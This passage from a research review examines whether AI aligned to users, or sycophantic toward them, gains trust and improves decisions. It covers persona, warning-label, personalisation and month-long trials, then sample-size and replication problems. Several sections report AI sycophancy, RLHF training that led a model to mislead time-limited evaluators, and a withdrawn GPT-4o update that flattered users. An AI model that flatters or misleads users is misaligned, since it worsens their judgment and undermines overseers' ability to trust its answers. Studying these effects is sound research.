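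In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about a mistaken delivery of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5. Revision raised the scores by 0.30 points on average, and Naveed and Fain detected no difference in final quality between personas. Users of the objective persona scored 0.03 points higher than users of the baseline, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The upper end is more than half the average improvement from revision, so the objective persona could still have a worthwhile advantage.

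The trust ratings and the writing scores also come from different people doing different tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that an AI can lose its users' trust without their work getting worse, but they do not show this for any one group of users. Naveed and Fain add that their instructions changed both the AI's tone and its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective persona's tone rather than its disagreement.

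### Evidence that sycophancy does little harm or wins little trust

The most important contrary evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which covers far more kinds of decision than any other study in this section. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one that the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

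The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leaning. It narrowed the gap between those leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat. On tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

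This is good evidence that consulting a somewhat sycophantic AI can be better than consulting none. But the comparison between the two chatbots shows the effect of siding with the user, and its results agree better with the other studies. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. Errors also fell less than with the ordinary chatbot, although this difference was not significant in every analysis.

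The experiment does contradict the other studies on user approval. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. None of these questions measured trust directly, but the results provide no evidence that people prefer extra sycophancy.

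Differences in what the studies compared help reconcile these findings. Sycophantic AI earned more trust than an AI that disapproved of the user, but it earned about the same approval as an ordinary chatbot, or slightly less. Ordinary chatbots already agree with users a great deal. The type of decision probably matters too. Estimating a tax bill rarely affects people's self-respect, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved.

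Sycophancy also has several components. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that separates three of them. Participants read a conversation between a chatbot and another person, then rated how sycophantic the chatbot was and how much they trusted it. The table shows how each component correlated with trust in two samples.

| Component | Example of an item | First sample (291 people) | Second sample (295 people) |
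|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | −.01 | .02 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −.26 | −.34 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation | .24 | .25 |

If agreement by itself won trust, the first row should show a clear positive correlation. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately, siding with the user had a significant overall effect on trust but a warm, human-like tone did not, which is evidence against attributing the trust in other studies to a sycophantic AI's enthusiasm. A simpler explanation for the lack of a clear correlation is that the participants of Rehani and colleagues were onlookers, who may have thought that the stranger the AI agreed with was wrong. As in the hostage study, a good general impression could also have raised the scores for both excitement and trust.

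### Whether trust is what makes people follow the advice

The argument that alignment leads to better outcomes assumes that people rely on an AI because they trust it. Two experiments suggest that a sycophantic AI can influence people for reasons that have little to do with trust.

In one of the vignette experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the texts were identical. Participants trusted the supposed human more, by 0.56 points for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust. Yet the stated source had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the reply influenced them about as much when they trusted its source less.

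In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to lower trust. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first banner disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI, and it had no detectable effect. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

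The two explicit warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered performance trust by 0.11. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the AI but not its influence on them.

The data support this less firmly than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered performance trust. The confidence intervals run from −0.19 to 0.03 and from −0.20 to 0.02. Before collecting data, the researchers decided to count a warning as ineffective only if the interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four tests of the explicit warnings met this standard, the test of the stronger warning's effect on willingness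 to repair. Since everyone talked to a sycophantic AI, the experiment also cannot show how much influence a warning could have removed.

The experiment with human and AI sources is more persuasive because it shifted moral trust by a whole point. Together, the two studies give reason to doubt that trust ratings show how much an AI steers its users. An AI that supplies one-sided arguments or reassurance may sway even people who are wary of it.

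### Approval as evidence of alignment

Developers have long used people's approval to judge whether an AI is aligned. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the preferences of hired annotators who compared its answers. Annotators then preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This showed that training on preferences produces answers people like, but not that people who act on those answers are better off.

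In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared human approval of a model's answers with their correctness before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT. After this training, human evaluators with limited time approved more of the model's answers to reading and programming questions, but the model was no better at the tasks. The evaluators had become more likely to accept wrong answers.

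The same problem has affected a widely used product. Bo and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate an AI lower for disagreeing with them, as they did in Naveed and Fain's study, a developer who trains on those ratings will tend to produce an AI that disagrees less.

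### Alignment to views and alignment to interests

A defender of alignment can object that sycophancy is the wrong thing to test, because a sycophantic AI matches what users say or currently believe, whereas an aligned AI should serve their interests. Someone who wants to keep a friend gains little from an AI that blames the friend for every quarrel. Batista and Griffiths similarly write that current methods train models to align with our values but also reward them for aligning with our views. Some students in Bo and colleagues' study also noticed this difference. One said the sycophantic chatbot "just does what you ask it to do", while the other chatbot offered ideas the student had not thought of.

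On this view, the objective persona in Naveed and Fain's study may have been the best aligned of the four. They cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they want from AI. But participants in Naveed and Fain's study trusted the objective persona less than the ordinary one.

The objection is sound as a definition, but it also weakens the evidence in favour of alignment, because most of the supporting studies measure alignment by agreement with stated views or choices. Yokoi and Nakayachi matched the AI to participants' verdicts on dilemmas, and McVay and colleagues matched it to medics' choices. Neither team checked whether the matching AI served the participants' interests, and a sycophantic AI that repeated their answers would have counted as aligned in both studies. Researchers must apply the same definition of alignment whether agreement raises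 trust or harms judgment.

This reply applies to some studies more than others. Values such as security or achievement are more general than an opinion about a particular case, so an AI that shares a user's values can still tell the user that their opinion is wrong. The AI in Bhat and colleagues' search task adopted the participant's priorities but could recommend an action the participant would not have chosen. The sycophancy experiments provide little evidence about such systems.

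If alignment means serving a user's interests, an aligned AI benefits its user almost by definition, so experiments have little left to confirm. They can still test whether developers can identify those interests and whether people will accept an AI that acts on them. Someone also has to decide what the interests are. In the live chats about real conflicts, the researchers treated making amends as the better outcome, but some participants might reasonably have disagreed.

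The debugging study largely avoids this dispute, because the students' task was to make their programs work better. The sycophantic chatbot was aligned with their beliefs about the program, while the corrective one served their goal. Students got much better results with the corrective chatbot but did not rate it as more reliable.

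## Following users for weeks instead of minutes

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, asked participants right after the chat how willing they were to make amends. A lasting benefit can't show up that quickly, because advice about a job or a friendship takes time to act on and more time to help. People may also enjoy a new AI partly because it is new.

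Trust also takes time to settle, as users learn what the AI's advice does for them, so a questionnaire after one session can't distinguish a good first impression from a real fit. The trust model from Bhat and colleagues' search task can illustrate this. Average trust in the model is α/(α + β), where each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI seems to share its user's values and starts at 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80, while another starts at 5/(5 + 5) = 0.50. If both succeed in 70 of 100 recommendations, trust ends at 78/110 = 0.71 for the first and 75/110 = 0.68 for the second, so the early gap almost disappears. If the first AI does serve its user better, and succeeds 80 times to the other's 60, trust ends at 0.80 and 0.59.

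Four trials published in 2025 and 2026 followed users for five days to four weeks. The researchers varied how much the AI knew about the user, how warmly it behaved, or what people talked to it about, but none varied alignment itself.

### Personal advice and what came of it

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied 2,302 adults chosen to represent the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their own situation. Most then discussed a personal problem for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, while a control group talked to it about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, participants said whether they had followed the AI's advice and repeated the well-being questionnaires they had filled in before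 and after the chat.

In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. (These figures come from the second version of the paper, dated 20 November 2025.)

The researchers also randomly varied whether the advice-giving AI's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, practical steps, and whether the AI received personal information. According to the prompts printed in the paper, both the personalised and the non-personalised AI received the topic and the participant's answer to a question about it. The personalised AI also received the participant's demographic details and questionnaire scores. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding this background to what the participant had already said about the problem.

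Personalisation was the only one of the three features that reliably changed how many people followed the advice. It raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the 95% credible interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points. Well-being at follow-up was also 0.05 higher with the personalised AI (0.01 to 0.08). Such scores are normally scaled so that one unit is about one standard deviation, which would make this difference very small.

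At follow-up, the personalised group's well-being was no different from the hobby group's (a difference of 0.00, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.06). The non-personalised group must therefore have ended up about 0.05 below the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal information probably offset a negative effect of discussing one's problems and did not make people better off than a casual chat would have.

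Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had discussed a hobby, by 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15). At follow-up the difference was 0.02 and no longer distinguishable from zero, so a study that ended after the first session would have shown only the harm.

People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than those who did not. But in the hobby group, people who followed the AI's suggestions also improved more, by 0.17. Motivated people may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better anyway, and no one can randomly assign people to follow advice.

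More than 60% of participants reported following the advice even on high-stakes decisions. The trial did not measure whether this reliance was appropriate, so the higher rate for the personalised AI is not in itself a benefit.

### A month with a warmer AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by several of the same researchers. They altered the open model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. This vector controlled how relationship-seeking the model was, which covered its humour, simulated emotion, talk about itself and signs of interest in the user. The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to produce five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal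 to very warm.

In the main study, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version of the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to an AI that had summaries of their earlier conversations or one that started afresh each time. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so differences between the studies are weaker evidence than differences within them.

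The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The first seven rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome over the month, or at its end | Warm minus cold | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Yes |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | Yes |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Yes |
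| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Yes |
| Reliance on the AI, as reported by the user | +2.7 | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Yes |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | No |
| Social health | +0.04 | No |

Novelty accounted for much of participants' early liking for the warm versions. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. A single-session study would have overstated the lasting difference almost threefold. Participants found the moderately warm version most appealing and liked the warmest one less.

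By contrast, participants' sadness when each week's conversations ended, a measure of attachment, increased over the month, and it increased faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the AI more while liking it less. But most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end of the study. The result for emotional health is clearer, because the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which leaves room for only a very small benefit or harm from warmth.

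The versions differed in sycophancy as well as warmth. In tests without human participants, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the multiplier went from −1.5 to 1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants encountered. The effects in the table could therefore be partly due to the AI agreeing with people more.

The memory condition is closer to alignment, because an AI that remembers a user can adapt to them. Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, or on their emotional or social health after a month. It did move their view of the AI about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", and it made AI in general seem about 4.5 points more conscious to them.

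*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial from Google DeepMind, compared two kinds of personalisation with none. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Depending on the group, the AI drew on summaries of earlier conversations, on a long survey about the person's life and personality, or on neither. How competent and useful participants found the AI, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, not personalisation. Without the non-personalised group, the researchers could easily have credited personalisation with these changes. Personalisation did affect how receptive people were to advice and how much they disclosed.

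Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the small effect they found may be a lower limit, since commercial chatbots can accumulate much more information about a user. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks of memory did not produce larger benefits, which is some evidence against this. But the suggestion was about whether users follow advice, while the clearest null results for memory are for liking and health. The two studies also gave the AI different kinds of information. Questionnaire scores may help an AI most in a first conversation, when it has little other information about the user.

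### People who chose the AI and people assigned to it

A trial that assigns everyone to an AI includes people who would never have used it. Two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) show why this matters. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, told them which, and let them chat for five minutes. The analysis covers 944 people.

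Among people who had wanted the AI, those who got it rated the conversation 1.2 points more satisfying and 1.1 points more enjoyable, on 7-point scales, than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human did not find the AI significantly more empathetic or enjoyable than a human partner, but they did rate it about half a point more satisfying, so the "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. An automated judge rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whichever partner people had wanted, which suggests the difference came from how people received the replies.

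The researchers randomly assigned participants' partners but not their preferences. People who choose an AI may like AI more, so the experiments do not show that offering a choice improves the experience. But the results also show that an average over everyone can hide two different effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI improves the experience by 1 point for people who want it and has no effect on the rest. The average gain would be 0.65 points in a trial where 65% of participants want it, and 0.25 points where 25% do. Neither average matches the gain for someone who downloads the AI by choice (1 point) or someone who uses it only because an employer requires it (zero).

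How many people want the AI depends heavily on the alternative. About two-thirds of participants in these two experiments preferred the AI to a stranger. But at the start of the same paper's longer trial, where the human could be a friend or relative, only 25% named an AI among their preferred partners for discussing personal issues.

The same problem would affect a trial of alignment, because people who seek out an AI that shares their values may respond differently from people who are given one. Researchers can estimate the effect for each group if they ask about preferences before random assignment, as Shi and colleagues did. Kirk and colleagues also recorded preferences beforehand and classed 56% of participants as enthusiasts about human-like AI and 44% as sceptics. Their main results held when they controlled for this, but this statistical control does not show whether enthusiasts and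 sceptics responded differently.

The longer trial, run with OpenAI, required everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, so it did not separate people who would choose to use it from those who would not. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. The share of participants who named an AI as a preferred partner for personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who named a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (Participants could name both.) The share naming an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and 9.5 among those given a free choice, but fell by 1.2 among those assigned non-personal topics.

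People's preferences partly depend on what they have been using, so if users of an aligned AI say after a month that they would choose it again, familiarity may be part of the reason. Shi and colleagues report what people said they would prefer, but not whom they actually turned to or whether they were better off.

### Who stays, what they report and what they are compared with

Longer trials lose participants, and the ones who leave may be the least satisfied. Suppose half of 100 users rate an AI 6 out of 7 and half rate it 3, for an average of 4.5. If 40 of the dissatisfied users drop out, the average rises to 5.5 even though no one's rating has changed.

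Dropout was low in the two British trials. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up by Luettgau and colleagues, and 91% of those who began the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues reached the final session. Neither team found that dropout differed between groups. Paying people to come back helps keep dropout low, but it also retains people who would otherwise have stopped using the AI.

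The ChatGPT trial enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 1,911 completed the first survey, and the analysis covers 981. As planned in advance, the researchers excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or surveys. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the group assigned personal topics had named an AI as a preferred partner at the start, compared with 24.9% of those with a free choice and 20.2% of those assigned non-personal topics. If the groups were equal in size, random assignment would produce differences this large in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been more likely to leave the group that required it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preference, which removes this difference but not others that may have come with it.

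Luettgau and colleagues also had to rely on participants' own reports of whether they followed the advice, and they acknowledge that participants may misremember or give the answer that seems expected. A small difference between the groups in these errors would be enough to explain the effect of personalisation. Suppose 60% of each group followed the advice. If 34% of the others in one group and 44% in the other wrongly said they had, the reported figures would be 73.6% and 77.6%.

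Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. The 44% who said goodbye had reported more sadness than those who left. The warm versions led to more sadness on the questionnaire than the cold ones, but not to significantly more goodbyes, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

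Whether an AI appears to help or harm can depend on what the control group does. Luettgau and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Their control group chatted about hobbies, which also temporarily improved well-being. Their finding that personal advice brought no lasting improvement therefore means no more improvement than a chat about hobbies. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people who had emotional conversations for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics for a month, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. The comparison between the personalised and non-personalised groups avoids this problem, because both had the same kind of conversation.

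### Knowing the user and sharing the user's values

| Trial | What differed between groups | How close this is to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Demographic details and questionnaire scores | Close: the AI had more information about the user |
| Kirk and colleagues, memory | Summaries of earlier conversations | Close: the AI could adapt to the user |
| Kirk and colleagues, steering | Warmth towards the user | Distant, and mixed with sycophancy |
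| Akbulut and colleagues | Survey answers, earlier conversations or neither | Close: the AI could adapt to the user |
| Shi and colleagues, five-minute experiments | An AI or a human partner | Not a test of alignment |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | The topic of conversation | Not a test of alignment |

Personalisation could lead to alignment, since an AI needs to know something about its users before it can reflect their values. But an AI can know a great deal about someone and still advise them according to priorities they don't share. Two people of the same age and income might both sleep badly and work 60 hours a week, but one considers the work worth the strain, while the other would give up a promotion for evenings with the children. An AI that knew only their circumstances would have reason to give both the same advice.

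None of the three personalisation experiments checked whether personalisation made the AI's advice match users' values better, so their small effects do not show that alignment has small effects. The results do count against the looser claim that people will be noticeably better off simply because an AI knows them. After two to four weeks, personalisation had made a very small difference to well-being in one trial and no detectable difference in the other.

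## Checking sample size and replication

A study may detect no difference because there is no difference worth having, or because the study was too small to find one. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants, so it could rule out all but a very small effect of the AI's warmth on emotional health. The second search experiment by Bhat and colleagues had only 24 participants. It found no significant difference in team performance between an AI that adapted to the participant's priorities and one that didn't, but this is much weaker evidence that adapting makes no difference.

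### The chance of finding a real effect

Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If each person tries both versions of an AI, the number of people needed is approximately

n = (2.8 / d)²

Here d is the average difference between a person's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would miss it because their estimates would be too small. For only 20% to miss it, the true effect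 must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The standard error of d is about 1/√n, so d must be at least 2.8/√n, which gives the formula, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Bhat and colleagues report the average and spread of scores for each version of the AI, but not how strongly a person's scores with different versions were correlated. If that correlation was 0.5, the difference between a person's scores with two versions varies across people as much as the scores themselves do, so we can calculate the effect size d from the published figures.

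| Experiment 2 (24 people) | Trust (0 to 1) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|
| Average with the non-learner | 0.42 | 45.9 |
| Average with the adaptive learner | 0.65 | 51.6 |
| Standard deviation, roughly | 0.20 | 17.5 |
| d | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Chance of detecting an effect of this size | Over 99% | About 34% |
| People needed for 80% power | 8 or 9 | About 74 |

(The last two rows come from a slightly more exact calculation than the formula, which gives 6 and 72 people.)

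So 24 people were more than enough to detect the difference in trust, but too few to reliably detect the difference in performance. If adapting to the user improves performance by as much as it seemed to, two out of three experiments of this size would show no significant difference. At the stricter threshold that Bhat and colleagues used to compare the versions in pairs, four out of five would show none.

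The power estimates depend somewhat on the assumed correlation between a person's scores. The test statistic for performance in Experiment 1 implies a correlation of about 0.6. With that value, the chance of detecting the effect in Experiment 2 rises to 40%, and about 60 people would be enough for 80% power.

The companion chapter, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, nevertheless states that objective performance "was the same" with all three versions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse to 13 points better with the adaptive learner. A 13-point gain on a score of 46 would be well worth having. To show that two versions perform equally well, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule it out, as Ibrahim and colleagues tried to do with their warning labels.

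Between-subjects studies need many more participants than within-subjects studies. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (*Have I Got the Power?*, 2022) calculate that detecting an effect of d = 0.5 with 80% power takes 64 people in each group, and that 30 in each group give only about a 47% chance of detecting it. The cruise control experiment by Verberne and colleagues almost exactly matches the smaller design, with 61 people in two groups and an observed d of about 0.5.

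Statistical power also affects how to interpret the early null results in DARPA's triage programme. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medical professionals, whereas McVay and colleagues later found a correlation of .22 among military medics. Detecting a correlation of that size with 80% power takes about 160 independent observations, and with 32 the chance of detecting it is less than one in four. Several ratings from each person would raise that chance, but the earlier result still hardly contradicts the later one.

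Very large studies have the opposite problem. Bartlett and colleagues warn that trivial differences can be statistically significant in online experiments with hundreds or thousands of people. For example, the trial by Luettgau and colleagues had more than 2,000 participants, enough to detect a difference in well-being of about 0.05 standard deviations, which hardly any user would notice.

### Why small studies exaggerate

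A small study that finds an effect will probably overstate it. With 24 people, a difference must reach a d of about 0.42 to be significant. If the true value is 0.33, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least a quarter too high, and these estimates average about 0.57, or 1.7 times the true value. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022), a review of whether results in human-robot research can be trusted, calls this the "winner's curse".

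The error can also carry over into later studies. Suppose a second team uses the published figure of 0.57 to plan a new study. The formula gives (2.8/0.57)² ≈ 24 people, so a study of that size again has a one-in-three chance of detecting the true effect. If the team misses the effect, they may wrongly conclude that the first team was mistaken, and if they detect it, they will probably publish another inflated estimate.

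The exaggeration shrinks as power grows. With 200 people, nearly every estimate of a true value of 0.33 would be significant, and the significant ones would average very close to 0.33. The trust result in Experiment 2 is also fairly safe from this exaggeration, because it lies far above the significance threshold. If the true effect were only half as large as the one observed, the experiment would still have had a 77% chance of detecting it. The size of the effect is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the rise in trust runs from about 0.15 to 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1.

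The cruise control result is more doubtful. With 61 people, the difference in trust had to reach a d of about 0.43 to be significant on the one-sided test that Verberne and colleagues used. A true effect of 0.3 could easily have produced the published 0.5, but an observed effect of 0.3 would not have been significant, so it is safer to treat 0.5 as an optimistic estimate.

### Many ratings from few people

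Researchers often collect several ratings from each participant, so a study can have far more data points than people. The extra ratings are worth less than ratings from new people, because someone who trusts one AI will tend to trust the next one too. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between ratings from the same person. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. In the study by McVay and colleagues, 64 medics gave three or four ratings each. If each had given four, there would be 256 ratings. With a ρ of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the 256 ratings would be equivalent to about 135 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to only 64, because each person's later ratings would add no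 information to the first.

This appears to matter for the published results. McVay and colleagues report p = .002 for one of their correlations of about .22. A standard test gives that value if the 192 ratings, three from each of 64 people, are treated as independent. If ratings from the same person are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the 192 ratings provide only as much information as 120 independent ones, and p rises to about .02, which is still significant but weaker evidence.

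This correction applies in full when some people rate only an aligned AI and others rate only a misaligned one, but it is too harsh for some other comparisons. In the triage study, each medic rated both, so a medic's general tendency to give high ratings cancels out when the two are compared. A good analysis separates differences between people from changes within a person, as *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) did for trust and delegation. Participants were willing to delegate more to the AI on tasks where they trusted it more than they usually did. A correlation across all the ratings could not have shown this, because it might only mean that more trusting people also delegate more.

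Even with repeated ratings, a small study can give imprecise estimates on some questions. In the same experiment, some participants could inspect and edit a graph of the situation. The graph had no significant effect on how often participants' willingness to delegate didn't match their trust, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 3.23, so the graph could have cut the odds of a mismatch by nearly half or more than tripled them.

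### Many people and few scenarios

The scenarios in an experiment are also a sample, drawn from all the situations in which someone might use an AI. Having only a few scenarios limits what a study can show, just as having only a few participants does, and recruiting more people doesn't solve this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment raises trust by an average of 0.3 standard deviations over all moral dilemmas, and that this effect varies across dilemmas with a standard deviation of 0.4. An experiment with k dilemmas then has a standard error of at least 0.4/√k, however many people take part.

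| Dilemmas | Smallest possible margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.39 |
| 8 | ±0.28 |
| 30 | ±0.14 |

A study with four dilemmas can show what happens in those four, but researchers could not use it to establish that the average effect across dilemmas in general is above zero, even with a million participants. With one dilemma, they cannot estimate how much the effect varies between dilemmas.

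Yokoi's experiments on self-driving cars show this variation. Most people preferred to save the larger number in one dilemma but not in the next, and agreeing with the car's choice raised trust in some experiments but not in others. Yet many studies relevant to alignment use very few situations. Mehrotra and colleagues used one hostage rescue, and Smith and colleagues used four triage scenarios. The vignette experiments by Cheng and colleagues used four quarrels, so their roughly 1,600 participants provide precise estimates for only four cases. Park and colleagues did somewhat better by asking each of their 121 participants about eight everyday dilemmas. Conlon and Schwardmann used 30 decisions, so their average result is a better guide to decisions they did not test.

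Researchers can include more scenarios without adding to each participant's workload by giving participants different scenarios, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. A reader can also check whether the statistical model treated the scenarios as a sample from a larger set or as a fixed list. If it treated them as a fixed list, the confidence interval applies only to those scenarios.

### How many people usually take part

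Bhat and colleagues' samples of 24 and 30 are normal for their field. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, examined the papers from the 2014 edition of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. For the conference's papers from 2019 to 2023, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, used a language model to extract statistics and checked them for errors. Leichtmann and colleagues collected sample sizes from recent meta-analyses of human-robot experiments. (A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate.)

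| Survey | Studies covered | Typical number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Caine | 560 user studies, CHI 2014 | Median 18, most often 12 |
| Leichtmann and colleagues | Four meta-analyses of human-robot studies | Medians of 21, 22, 29 and 37 |
| Ortloff and colleagues | 599 quantitative papers, CHI 2019 to 2023 | Median 50 between-subjects, 28.5 within-subjects |

The higher numbers in the last row don't prove that samples have grown, because Caine also counted interviews and other qualitative work, which needs fewer people. Even so, 50 people split into two groups is a small sample. Ortloff and colleagues put a medium-sized effect at d = 0.44 for between-subjects studies at CHI. A study with 25 people in each group has about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

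Small within-subjects studies can detect large effects but will miss many moderate ones. With 17 participants, the chance of detecting an effect is about 87% if it is large (d = 0.8) but only 49% if it is medium (d = 0.5). Caine gives 49% as the chance of detecting a large effect, which is too pessimistic because researchers normally call a d of 0.5 medium.

Few researchers seem to run a power analysis before collecting data. Bartlett and colleagues looked at 68 experimental papers from two human-robot interaction conferences and found a power analysis in five, two of which reported one done only after the data were collected. Ortloff and colleagues cite a similar count for CHI, where 5 of 519 experimental papers used one.

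Much of the difference in sample size comes from how people take part. In Caine's survey, the median was 15 participants for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones. Alignment studies show the same divide. Online experiments on sycophancy and personal advice often have hundreds or thousands of participants, but they mostly measure attitudes and intentions. Experiments with longer tasks, such as searching a town or repairing a program, tend to have a few dozen. As a result, the literature provides more precise estimates of what users think of an AI than of whether it helps them perform better.

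### What happened when researchers repeated studies

Repeating a study with new participants is the most direct check on whether its result was a fluke. Leichtmann and colleagues report that a large psychology project tried to replicate 100 published findings and confirmed only 39. Researchers in human-robot interaction have carried out far fewer replications.

The most relevant replication effort concerns trust in robots. Ullman, Aladia and Malle doubted one of their own findings because the original study had only 42 participants. According to Leichtmann and colleagues, Ullman's team repeated the study with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the same robot, and with 396 people online. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and Ullman and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their main finding had been a false positive.

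Leichtmann and colleagues describe three other replication attempts. In one, Leichtmann and Nitsch tested with 107 people whether the tendency to give polite, socially desirable answers, known from studies with computers, also occurs with a humanoid robot, and did not find it. A virtual-reality version of another robot experiment also failed to reproduce the original result, but with only 38 participants it would probably have missed a real effect. Teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico did reproduce an effect from psychology with a robot, though lost data prevented two of the teams from testing a second hypothesis about how people perceive the robot.

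Four cases are too few to estimate how often such studies replicate. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2024 IEEE RO-MAN workshop, describes the size of the problem as still unknown. A replication can also fail when the original was right, because a different robot, country or year can change the result.

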